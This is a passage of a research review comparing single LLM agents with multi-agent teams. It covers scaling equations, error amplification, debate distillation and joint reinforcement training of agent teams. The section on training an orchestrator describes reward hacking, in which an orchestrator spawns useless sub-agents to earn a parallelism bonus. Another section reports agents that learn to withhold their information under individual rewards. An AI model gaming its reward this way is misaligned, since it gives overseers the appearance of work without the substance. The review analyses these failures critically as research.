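The threshold comes from an equation that predicts a system's score from 19 terms, such as the model's general capability and the number of tools. Let *P* be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The main terms for team size make the effect of adding agents proportional to

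0.040 − 0.236*P*

This is zero when *P* is about 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45 per cent. Above that, more agents lower the predicted score.

The evidence for the threshold is weak. The 95 per cent interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for the second number rose from 0.004 to 0.105, so the pattern could be due to chance.

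They nevertheless state in their conclusion that the finding passes this test with a p-value of 0.004. That p-value belongs to another term in their table, which shows only that scores tend to be higher on tasks where single agents also score well.

The structure of the tasks could explain the results in the table at least as well. Single agents scored about the same on financial analysis, web research and command-line tasks, but teams did much better than single agents only on financial analysis. Single agents scored higher on office work than on Minecraft, yet the best team scored slightly higher than a single agent on office work and 22 points lower on Minecraft. With so few benchmarks, any explanation of the differences between them is tentative.

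The equation has limited predictive power. It explains about 37 per cent of the variation in configurations left out of the fit, but a version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent. Kim and colleagues report that the equation correctly predicts the best structure for 87 per cent of left-out configurations. When they applied it to three newer models, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would be best.

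### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. This does not mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks on average, and 17 times that rate would be more than 900 per cent.

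The paper defines two different measures. The first compares failure rates:

*A*<sub>task</sub> = *E*<sub>team</sub> / *E*<sub>one</sub>

where *E* is the share of tasks failed. Independent teams failed on 63.0 per cent, so their amplification is 63.0 / 53.4, or 1.18. For centralised teams it is 1.01. On financial analysis, where centralised teams did best, it is only 0.57, which means they made far fewer errors than single agents.

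The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 use the other measure, which estimates from the tokens in a trace how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues describe this estimate in words but give no formula, so readers can't recalculate it from the paper. Independent teams score worst on it, which is odd because their members never exchange messages. The paper's own classification of errors records no coordination failures for these teams.

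The advantage of centralised over independent teams is more believable than the size of the ratio. An orchestrator can compare answers before combining them, while nothing in an independent team catches a mistake. Errors from leaving out relevant context occurred at a rate of 8.3 per cent in centralised teams, 24.1 per cent in independent teams and 15.8 to 25.2 per cent in the baseline. This fits the arithmetic of trees, in which errors spread much less when the copy above catches bad answers.

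More communication was not always better. Hybrid teams had a coordination failure rate of 12.4 per cent, against 1.8 per cent for centralised teams. The independent teams were also an unusually weak version of working separately, because they did not compare their agents' answers as MAKER did by voting.

### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled computation more carefully. They limited thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning, but did not count prompts or final answers. A team had the same total limit as a single agent and had to divide it among its members. Leaving out prompts favors teams, because it ignores the computation agents use to read each other's messages.

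Tran and Kiela tested four models, with five kinds of team, on two sets of questions. Each question required several linked facts, such as who directed a film, where that person was born and which river runs through the town. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, workers take one step each and pass on their results, and another agent writes the answer. In the debate team, two agents answer and criticise each other before a third gives the final answer. The table shows the average percentage correct.

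| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela set aside the lowest limit because the models produced no useful reasoning with so few tokens. At every other limit, the single agent had the highest average, though the debate team came within a point of it at the two highest limits.

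The single agent often did this with less thinking, since each limit was only a maximum. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 200 to 300 thinking tokens alone and 500 to 600 in a sequential team. (Counts for Gemini models are approximate.)

The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is an exception. On the harder questions, its debate team beat the ordinary single agent by 3 to 5 percentage points at every token limit from 500 up. Asking the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering reduced the gap to 3 points or less. This suggests that teams don't always become less useful as models get stronger.

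Single agents and teams also made different mistakes. Of 1,175 harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only when working alone and 72 correctly only in a sequential team. The teams considered more possible answers but drifted further from the question. In 23 of the cases where only the single agent was right, the team had the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer.

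Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from that context. If the messages depend on the answer only through the context, a result called the data processing inequality gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose three agents each summarise a third of a report and a fourth answers from the summaries. An ideal agent with the whole report could write the same summaries itself and then answer by the same method. Its best possible error rate therefore can't be higher than the team's.

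The argument is valid, but it applies to an ideal reader with the full context and doesn't account for how hard the reasoning is. MAKER, for instance, succeeded by giving each agent a very short context and a single easy move. The argument also doesn't cover teams whose members look up new documents, because their messages can then contain information that wasn't in *C*. The HCH tree is meant to answer questions that no single copy could handle in one context.

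Tran and Kiela expected teams to become competitive when a single agent could not use its context well. They tested this by damaging the context in four ways, using one Qwen3 model and a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. The sequential team did better than the single agent when 70 per cent of the tokens were masked, and also when 70 per cent were replaced with random ones. At 30 per cent, the single agent was ahead in both tests.

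When the researchers deleted tokens instead of replacing them, the single agent kept a small lead even at the highest level of deletion. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is much closer to ordinary work than text with most of its words replaced at random. The experiment therefore supports teams only under rather artificial conditions.

### One agent with several skills

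Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, kept the division of labour but replaced each team of agents with a single agent that had one skill for each team member. A skill here is a description of an ability with instructions for using it and sometimes a tool. For example, a team with one agent to break up a maths problem, one to solve it and one to verify the answer became a single agent that wrote three sections in one reply.

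| Task | Team correct | One agent correct | Tokens, team | Tokens, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| Programming | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| Questions needing several facts | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

The single agent used 54 per cent fewer tokens on average and took about half as long. Much of the saving came from not sending the same text to several agents. The evidence on accuracy is limited. Li used only GPT-4o mini, and the two scores of 100 per cent show that the programs' syntax was valid, not that the programs worked.

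According to Li, a team can be converted into an equivalent single agent only if its steps can run in sequence, its members share the whole history, and they all use the same model. This excludes teams whose members have private information or must answer independently. A basic HCH tree doesn't meet the shared-history condition, because each copy sees only its own question. A single agent could divide the work the same way, but when it checked an answer, it would already have read the reasoning behind it.

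A single agent with too many skills also has trouble choosing among them. In tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Li found that the chance of picking the right skill from a library of *N* was roughly

*α* / (1 + (*N*/*κ*)<sup>*γ*</sup>)

Here *α* is the accuracy with few skills, *κ* is the library size at which accuracy has fallen by half, and *γ* sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o mini, *κ* was about 92 and *γ* about 1.7. Accuracy was above 90 per cent with up to 20 skills, but about 20 per cent with 200.

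Similar descriptions caused much of the difficulty. The models always chose correctly among 20 clearly different skills. When Li used ten pairs of similar skills, such as adding up numbers and finding their average, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 per cent. The models did better when they chose a broad category first and then a skill within it. Wentworth's shortage of good interfaces can therefore arise even inside a single agent, because the agent has to tell from short descriptions which of its skills a problem needs.

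### Whether stronger models need teams less

A team's benefit over a single agent can shrink because single agents need less help, even if team members misunderstand each other as often as before. Coordination errors can also become rarer without increasing that benefit, if single agents improve just as quickly. Changes in a team's benefit and changes in its rate of coordination errors therefore need separate evidence.

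To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues compared published results from teams using ChatGPT with their own results using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MBPP is another set of short programming problems, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Task | ChatGPT, one agent | ChatGPT, team | Gemini, one agent | Gemini, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0 | 87.7 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
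| MBPP | 52.2 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| GSM8K | 77 | 85 | 93.8 | 94.6 |

The gain fell from 8–21 points to 1–3. (The paper gives the 21-point gain as 10.7, but the scores differ by 20.7.) Some decline was inevitable, because a team can add at most 6.2 points to a score of 93.8. But the share of the single agent's errors that the team removed also fell, from 63 to 31 per cent on HumanEval, from 33 to 6 on MBPP and from 35 to 13 on GSM8K, so limited room for improvement doesn't explain the whole decline. Differences between the original experiments and the new ones might explain some of the rest.

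Another of their comparisons supports the opposite conclusion. When Gao and colleagues replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash, single agents and teams both solved more problems. But the number that only the team solved stayed about the same, as did the number that only the single agent solved, so the difference between their scores also stayed about the same.

Newer models can still benefit from a team on harder tasks. Kim and colleagues tested three of them on web research. With GPT-5.2, the best of four teams scored 48 per cent and a single agent 45. With Gemini 3 Pro the scores were 50 and 36, and with Gemini 3 Flash they were 48 and 34. Picking the best team after seeing the results exaggerates these gains, but the two Gemini gains are large. All three models had the same score for general capability, so that score alone isn't enough to predict how much a team will help.

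In Tran and Kiela's tests of several Gemini versions without a limit on thinking, both the single agent and the sequential team did better with stronger models, and the single agent usually kept a slight lead. Together, these results support the claim that teams lose most of their benefit on tasks that one agent can nearly always do. They don't show the same decline on tasks that remain hard.

Gao and colleagues propose sending some requests to a single agent and others to a team, and report that this improved accuracy by 1.1 to 12 per cent. The paper also reports savings, but inconsistently, with up to 20 per cent in the abstract and up to 88.1 per cent in the introduction.

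### Whether coordination errors become rarer

MAST offers some evidence that stronger models make fewer coordination errors. On the same 100 programming tasks, Cemri and colleagues' annotator marked task derailment in 76 ChatDev runs with the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama and in 9 with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Inter-agent misalignment as a whole was also much rarer with Qwen2.5-Coder, in both ChatDev and MetaGPT.

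MetaGPT's verification failures, however, hardly declined. The two models also differ in much more than their ability to coordinate. A model that struggles to write code or follow instructions will produce a confused conversation whatever its partner does. Both models are weak by current standards, so the comparison is poor evidence about whether the trend continues with stronger models.

In the more recent *CoCoBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 897 simulated household tasks. Each task requires two to four robots to coordinate in one of four ways. They might have to divide independent chores, close a cabinet only after everything is inside, share the only knife, or pass objects on by way of a table. The table below gives the percentage of tasks that each of five models completed.

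| Model | Dividing chores | Keeping the right order | Sharing a tool | Passing objects on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 94.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 85.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.4 | 47.1 | 75.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.0 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two strongest models were far better at keeping things in order, sharing, and passing objects on. They were surprisingly bad at dividing independent chores, which the small Qwen model did best. The reason is unclear, but the result means that overall capability doesn't predict every coordination skill.

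The average success rate across all 11 models fell from 48.8 per cent with two robots to 45.8 with three and 43.1 with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable, while InternVL3.5-8B fell from 16.9 per cent with two robots to 7.7 with four. Each team size had its own tasks and there was no test with one robot, so the results can't show whether using a team helped. Many of the weaker models' failures had little to do with coordination. More than half of the open-weight models' runs ended because the model ran out of steps or didn't format its replies as required.

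Also, the main results come from a single planner rather than an agent team as this report defines it. The planner saw what every robot saw and chose all their actions, so no agents had to communicate. Chen and colleagues tested separate planners with four of the models on 240 of the tasks. The success rate was 48.0 per cent with the central planner and 36.7 per cent when each robot had its own planner and could not send messages. Adding a shared message channel raised the separate planners' rate to 39.6 per cent, recovering only about a quarter of the loss.

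The strongest models' stable performance therefore shows that they can plan for four robots about as well as for two, but it gives much less evidence about whether four copies could keep each other informed. In other experiments where agents had to keep each other informed, better models did not always help. Claude Opus 4.6 still completed only half as many CooperBench tasks in ordinary pairs as alone, and reasoning reduced echoing in negotiations only slightly. As models improve, they seem to make fewer errors from not following instructions, but errors from not knowing what another agent knows or is doing have been more persistent. This gives some support to Wentworth's view that good interfaces are scarce.

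A strong model may also help a team more as a worker than as the orchestrator. In centralised teams doing web research, Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from the same company and tried each as the orchestrator, with the other as the workers. For all three companies, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 2 to 5 points higher than the reverse. With about 100 questions per test, each difference could be due to chance, but the consistent direction suggests that a good orchestrator can't easily make up for weak workers.

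### Large teams in practice

Developers have nevertheless used large teams of agents on real projects. Anthropic described its multi-agent research system in June 2025, and Kim and colleagues cite its figure that the system used 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. Tran and Kiela read the same account as attributing much of the system's apparent advantage to extra computation. In July 2026, a port of Bun, which runs JavaScript code, used about 50 agent workflows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had coordinated without being asked to.

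Such cases are good evidence that large teams can sometimes organise themselves well enough to finish a project. Without a controlled comparison, though, they don't show what one agent would have achieved with the same tools and number of tokens. Developers also tend to choose projects that divide easily, and they can change the design when a team gets stuck. Successful projects are more likely to attract attention than abandoned ones.

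A controlled test would give a team and a single agent the same project and the same budget, and repeat both runs several times. Even if both produced equally good programs, the team could be the better choice for a developer in a hurry, because a single agent might need weeks for work that a team can do in parallel in a few days.

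## Training agent teams together and distilling them

Most of the teams described so far used models trained to work alone or to help a human user. CooperBench's researchers expected the solution to be training models to cooperate, and developers have now tried this in two ways. Some train the members of a team together. Others train a single model to do what a team did, which is close to what iterated amplification proposes.

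### How practice differs from amplification

Current systems follow a cycle similar to iterated amplification, in which X learns to give its team's answer directly and then joins the next team:

1. A team of copies attempts a problem, often several times.
2. Software compares the results with a known answer.
3. Training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely, either in the team's members or in another model.
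4. The process continues with new problems and, in some systems, with the improved members.

Step 2 is the main difference. Christiano and colleagues don't assume anyone knows the right answer. X learns whatever the team concludes, and the reason to trust the conclusion is that a sensible person, or a close imitation of one, chose each subquestion and combined the replies.

Training is much easier with an answer key because software can use it to discard a team's wrong attempts. The remaining attempts can be useful training data even if the team is no better than a single copy of the model, so an improved model is not evidence that the team outperformed its members. But nobody has an answer key for designing a transit system, which is the kind of task amplification is meant for.

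Three recent systems use different training methods. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains all members of a team on a shared reward. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how the company trained an orchestrator. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on debates between copies of another.

| | Amplification | Jha and colleagues | *Kimi K2.5* | Luo and colleagues |
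|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who divides the work | A person, or a model imitating one | The agents, through messages | The orchestrator | Nobody, since all agents answer the same question |
| What training treats as good | The team's answer | A correct result | A successful, high-quality result | A correct answer and, in one version, good steps |
| What learns | The model behind the copies | The model behind the copies | The orchestrator | A separate, smaller model |
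| Improved copies form the next team | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### One reward for the whole team

Jha and colleagues trained teams of four copies of a small Qwen3 model. The agents had tools for sending and reading messages, but no roles or turn order. In one task, each agent privately received a number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in ascending order. The prompt explained the task and included an example of a message to everyone, so the agents had to follow a simple procedure reliably rather than invent one.

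Let *S* be 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *u* be the share of its token allowance that it uses. The team's reward is

*R* = *S* (1 − 0.25*u*)

A team that succeeds with half of its allowance earns 0.875. A failing team earns nothing, so it can't gain by giving up early. Eight teams attempt each problem separately, and training compares each team's reward with the average of the eight:

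*A* = (*R* − average reward) / standard deviation

Training makes everything the team's members wrote, including their messages, more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. For habits that are equally common in good and bad attempts, these effects roughly cancel out.

After 200 updates, the trained teams solved 93 per cent of new problems. Two controls had the same amount of practice. In one, each agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct, and these teams solved 13 per cent. In the other, the model learned to imitate whichever teams were succeeding at that point in training, and it solved 35 per cent.

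Unusually, the researchers also measured a coordination failure during training. Early on, about half of the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, every agent in about 80 per cent of teams sent its number to everyone exactly once, and hardly any agents checked their messages before sending. With individual rewards, more and more agents instead waited to read the others' numbers first, and many eventually stopped sending their own.

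This strongly supports Dai. With the same model and task, a conflict of interest introduced through the reward was enough to make agents withhold information. But agents also often kept quiet at the start of training, before any reward had given them a reason to, so conflicting interests can't be the whole explanation. The result also fits Shah's argument, since training produced one good protocol that every copy had. It is much weaker evidence about Wentworth's view, because a single number is about the easiest information to pass on.

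Zhang and colleagues found that ReMA's reasoner became lazy despite a shared reward. ReMA's planner could often solve a problem without help. The training used by Jha and colleagues also favours short runs, but the team would lose its reward if an agent withheld its number, because no other agent could work it out. Joint training may therefore prevent laziness best when the task needs every member.

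The poor result for imitation is indirect evidence that amplification could have problems too, since it also relies on imitation. A model trained to imitate successful teams learns everything they did, including sending pointless messages, and learns nothing from failed attempts. In amplification, however, the model being trained, X, imitates the team's answers and doesn't have to learn how its members talk to each other.

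In a second task, the agents searched a maze for an exit. The maze branched three ways at each junction and had 27 endpoints at its deepest level, only one of which was the exit. Any agent could find it alone, but a full search usually exceeded its token allowance. Every agent saw the doors listed in the same order, and copies tended to try the first door. Teams without messages therefore did much worse when the exit was behind the third door. Teams with messages did about equally well wherever the exit was, because agents claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished.

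In this task, a few messages overcame a habit that all the copies shared, cutting repeated exploration by nearly half. Removing the messages lowered success by 19 percentage points. A team of six also beat six agents trained to work alone by about 7 points, with the same training and token budgets. With four agents, the team's lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones, presumably because each agent could use the others' reports to reach the exit itself.

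The training carried over to larger teams only up to a point. On the number task, jointly trained teams of eight succeeded more than 20 times as often as teams trained by imitation, but every method struggled with teams of 16. As in HiddenBench, larger teams have more private facts to share. Trained agents also sometimes submitted a wrong list even when they had every number, or trusted an unchecked report.

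The models are small, the two tasks are artificial, and each condition had one training run, so the exact scores may not replicate. But the difference between 93 and 13 per cent is very large, and the change in the agents' messages explains it well.

### Training an orchestrator

Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator, not the sub-agents that carry out the parts of the task. According to *Kimi K2.5*, this avoids the problem of assigning credit among the sub-agents. The orchestrator treats their replies like web search results, and learns when to create sub-agents and what to ask them.

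Its reward has three parts:

*r* = *r*<sub>perf</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>parallel</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>finish</sub>

- *r*<sub>perf</sub> measures the success and quality of the final result.
- *r*<sub>parallel</sub> is a bonus for creating sub-agents. Without it, an orchestrator may settle into doing everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse.
- *r*<sub>finish</sub> rewards the completion of subtasks.

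The parallel bonus can reward an orchestrator for creating sub-agents that do nothing useful. Suppose an orchestrator solves half of its tasks, with or without sub-agents, and earns one point for each task it solves. If creating sub-agents adds 0.2 points for each task, the orchestrator can raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.7 without solving any more tasks. *Kimi K2.5* calls this spurious parallelism. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls it pseudo-parallelism and lists it among the forms of reward hacking specific to agent teams.

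The completion bonus is meant to prevent this, but it can't fully do so because trivial subtasks are easy to complete. As a stronger safeguard, Moonshot gradually reduces *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> to zero during training. The bonuses encourage the orchestrator to try parallel work early on, and by the end its reward depends only on the result.

Moonshot also limits a run by its critical steps, which measure how long the work takes when sub-agents run at the same time. For each stage, the software adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

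critical steps = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*S*<sub>main</sub> + max<sub>*i*</sub> *S*<sub>sub,*i*</sub>)

If the orchestrator takes one step to create three sub-agents, which then take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps, the orchestrator's one plus the longest sub-agent's 40. Dividing the same work equally would reduce the count to 21, so the orchestrator has a reason to divide work evenly. A useless fourth sub-agent that took five steps would not change the count. The reward used by Jha and colleagues does penalize such waste, because it counts every agent's tokens.

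The trained swarm, as Moonshot calls the team, beat a single agent on all three tests in the report:

| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (research questions) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (broad information gathering) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Most of the gain on BrowseComp didn't require a swarm. A single agent scored 74.9, achieving about four fifths of the gain, when the software simply discarded the agent's accumulated history as the context filled up. Moonshot's own test consists of tasks designed to reward parallel work, so a large gain there is unsurprising.

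These scores also reflect both the benefit of having a swarm and the benefit of training its orchestrator. Running the same swarm with an untrained orchestrator would separate the two. In the report, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rise together during training, but more parallel work is not necessarily better coordination. Moonshot has kept the method, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for its newer K3 product, gives a limit of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

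Kimi's orchestrator plays the role of H in amplification, but it learns whatever division of labour leads to good results instead of imitating a person's. It can therefore be trained without a person who knows how to divide the task, but this also means that no person has judged the division to be sensible. Spurious parallelism is a harmless example of what can go wrong, in which the orchestrator appeared to delegate work because it was rewarded for doing so.

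Some coordination decisions are also rarely trained. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* examined a selection of 84 works up to May 2026 and found no method that explicitly trains a team to decide when to stop, and only one that estimates what difference an individual message made. Stopping too early and leaving out a decisive message are two of the failures teams most need to correct.

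### Turning a debate into one model

*SMAGDi* (2025) first compared the team with a single agent, before any distillation. The team, running on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 84.2 per cent on one set of questions and 76.4 on another. The single agent scored 77.9 and 69.4, even though it had extra training and the team did not.

Luo and colleagues started with debates between five copies of a model, usually Qwen3-32B. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, with a preference for cases in which an agent had made a mistake and corrected it after criticism. They then trained smaller models on this material in three ways:

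- The student imitates the successful reasoning and the final answer.
- Another model picks out one to three successful solutions that differ from each other, and the student learns from all of them.
- A separate reward model learns to score individual steps, and the student trains by reinforcement learning on those scores.

On average, the students scored 4.8 per cent higher than before and slightly lower than the debating team. Gains averaged 4 to 6 per cent on the kind of problem the student had trained on, but only 1 to 3 per cent on other kinds. The step-scoring method was the most consistent.

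It is hard to know how much of this came from the debate. A student with 8 billion parameters or fewer was learning from a model with 32 billion, and it might have improved as much by imitating one copy of that model. In amplification, by contrast, X learns from a team of its own copies, which is a harder test. Luo and colleagues also tried a method in which the student learned from its own attempts, with no team at all. On school maths, this appears to have produced a gain of 0.99 per cent, compared with 1.62 for the distilled debate. (The paper gives the two numbers in the opposite order but states that its own method did better.)

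The gains were also very small in some settings. When the material came from AgentVerse, another framework for agent teams, the best score of an 8-billion-parameter student rose from 88.17 to 88.53 per cent on school maths and from 59.65 to 59.85 on medical questions.

Besides measuring accuracy, Luo and colleagues had another model rate the students' reasoning. The average score for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to between 3.48 and 4.07. The score for finding errors rose less, from 1.97 to at most 2.91. These ratings suggest that a single model can learn some of the habits of a debate, but they don't measure coordination failures, because a single model has no other agents to coordinate with.

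### Whether the cycle can continue

Iterated amplification depends on repeating the cycle, but Luo and colleagues went through it only once and never formed a new team from their students. Enlarging the team that produced the debates from 5 agents to 10 and then 20 improved an 8-billion-parameter student slightly each time, but by less and less. A 0.6-billion-parameter student gained nothing and sometimes got worse, perhaps because it could not absorb the longer and more varied arguments.

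Joint training repeats the cycle many times, with the agents in each new attempt running on the updated model. In the number task, a team that had often stayed silent succeeded almost every time after joint training. The model became a better team member but still needed the team, because distillation cannot teach an agent that holds one private number what the other three are.

*Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) is closer to the full cycle. It copies one model several times to make agents that propose answers and critics that evaluate them. After a debate, each agent trains on its own set of examples, and the improved agents debate again for a chosen number of rounds. Separate training is meant to keep the agents different so that they can keep learning from each other. The drawback is that the agents are no longer identical, and no single model has learned everything.

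Teams of identical copies are likely to reach a limit, because a team can't produce a better answer if none of its members does. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and every copy makes the same mistake on 15 of them. If each round of team training and distillation removes 30 per cent of the other errors, the model will get 32.5 questions wrong after one round and about 19 after five, but never fewer than 15.

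### What happens to the team's errors

Distilling a team into a single model removes every failure that depends on messages between agents, such as broken commitments and unanswered questions. The single model also doesn't use tokens to read other agents' text. It needs access to the information the team members had, so distillation suits debates, in which every agent sees the same question, much better than teams whose members have read different documents.

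Shared mistakes are harder to remove. If all five copies overlook the cost of food in the party problem and answer 8, designers with an answer key will discard all five solutions. The student won't learn the mistake, but it won't learn how to avoid it either. Without a key, designers might train the student on the majority answer, and it would learn that 8 is right.

Checking solutions against an answer key also lets through bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. If 70 of 100 solutions to yes-or-no questions are soundly reasoned and correct, and the other 30 are effectively guesses, about 15 of the guesses will also be right. Of the 85 solutions that pass, those 15, or about 18 per cent, will train the student to reason badly. Fewer bad solutions pass when a guess is less likely to be right, as in most maths problems.

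Scoring individual steps should help with this, and it brings training closer to amplification, in which each step must be trustworthy. But Luo and colleagues use a reward model that gives higher scores to steps that agree with the consensus of the debate, so a step can score well because every copy made the same mistake. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* warns of a related problem where a model and a judge from the same family drift together until the judge's scores mean little.

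Luo and colleagues found that distilled models were less uncertain about each next word of their reasoning, and took this as a sign of more coherent thinking. But a model that had thoroughly learned a mistake shared by the team's agents would also be less uncertain, so low uncertainty doesn't rule out such mistakes. A reader of a team's trace can see whether one agent objected, whereas the distilled model may give only the answer that won. Designers could rerun the full team on a sample of the distilled model's questions to find out what distillation had lost, but this would not reveal mistakes that both make.
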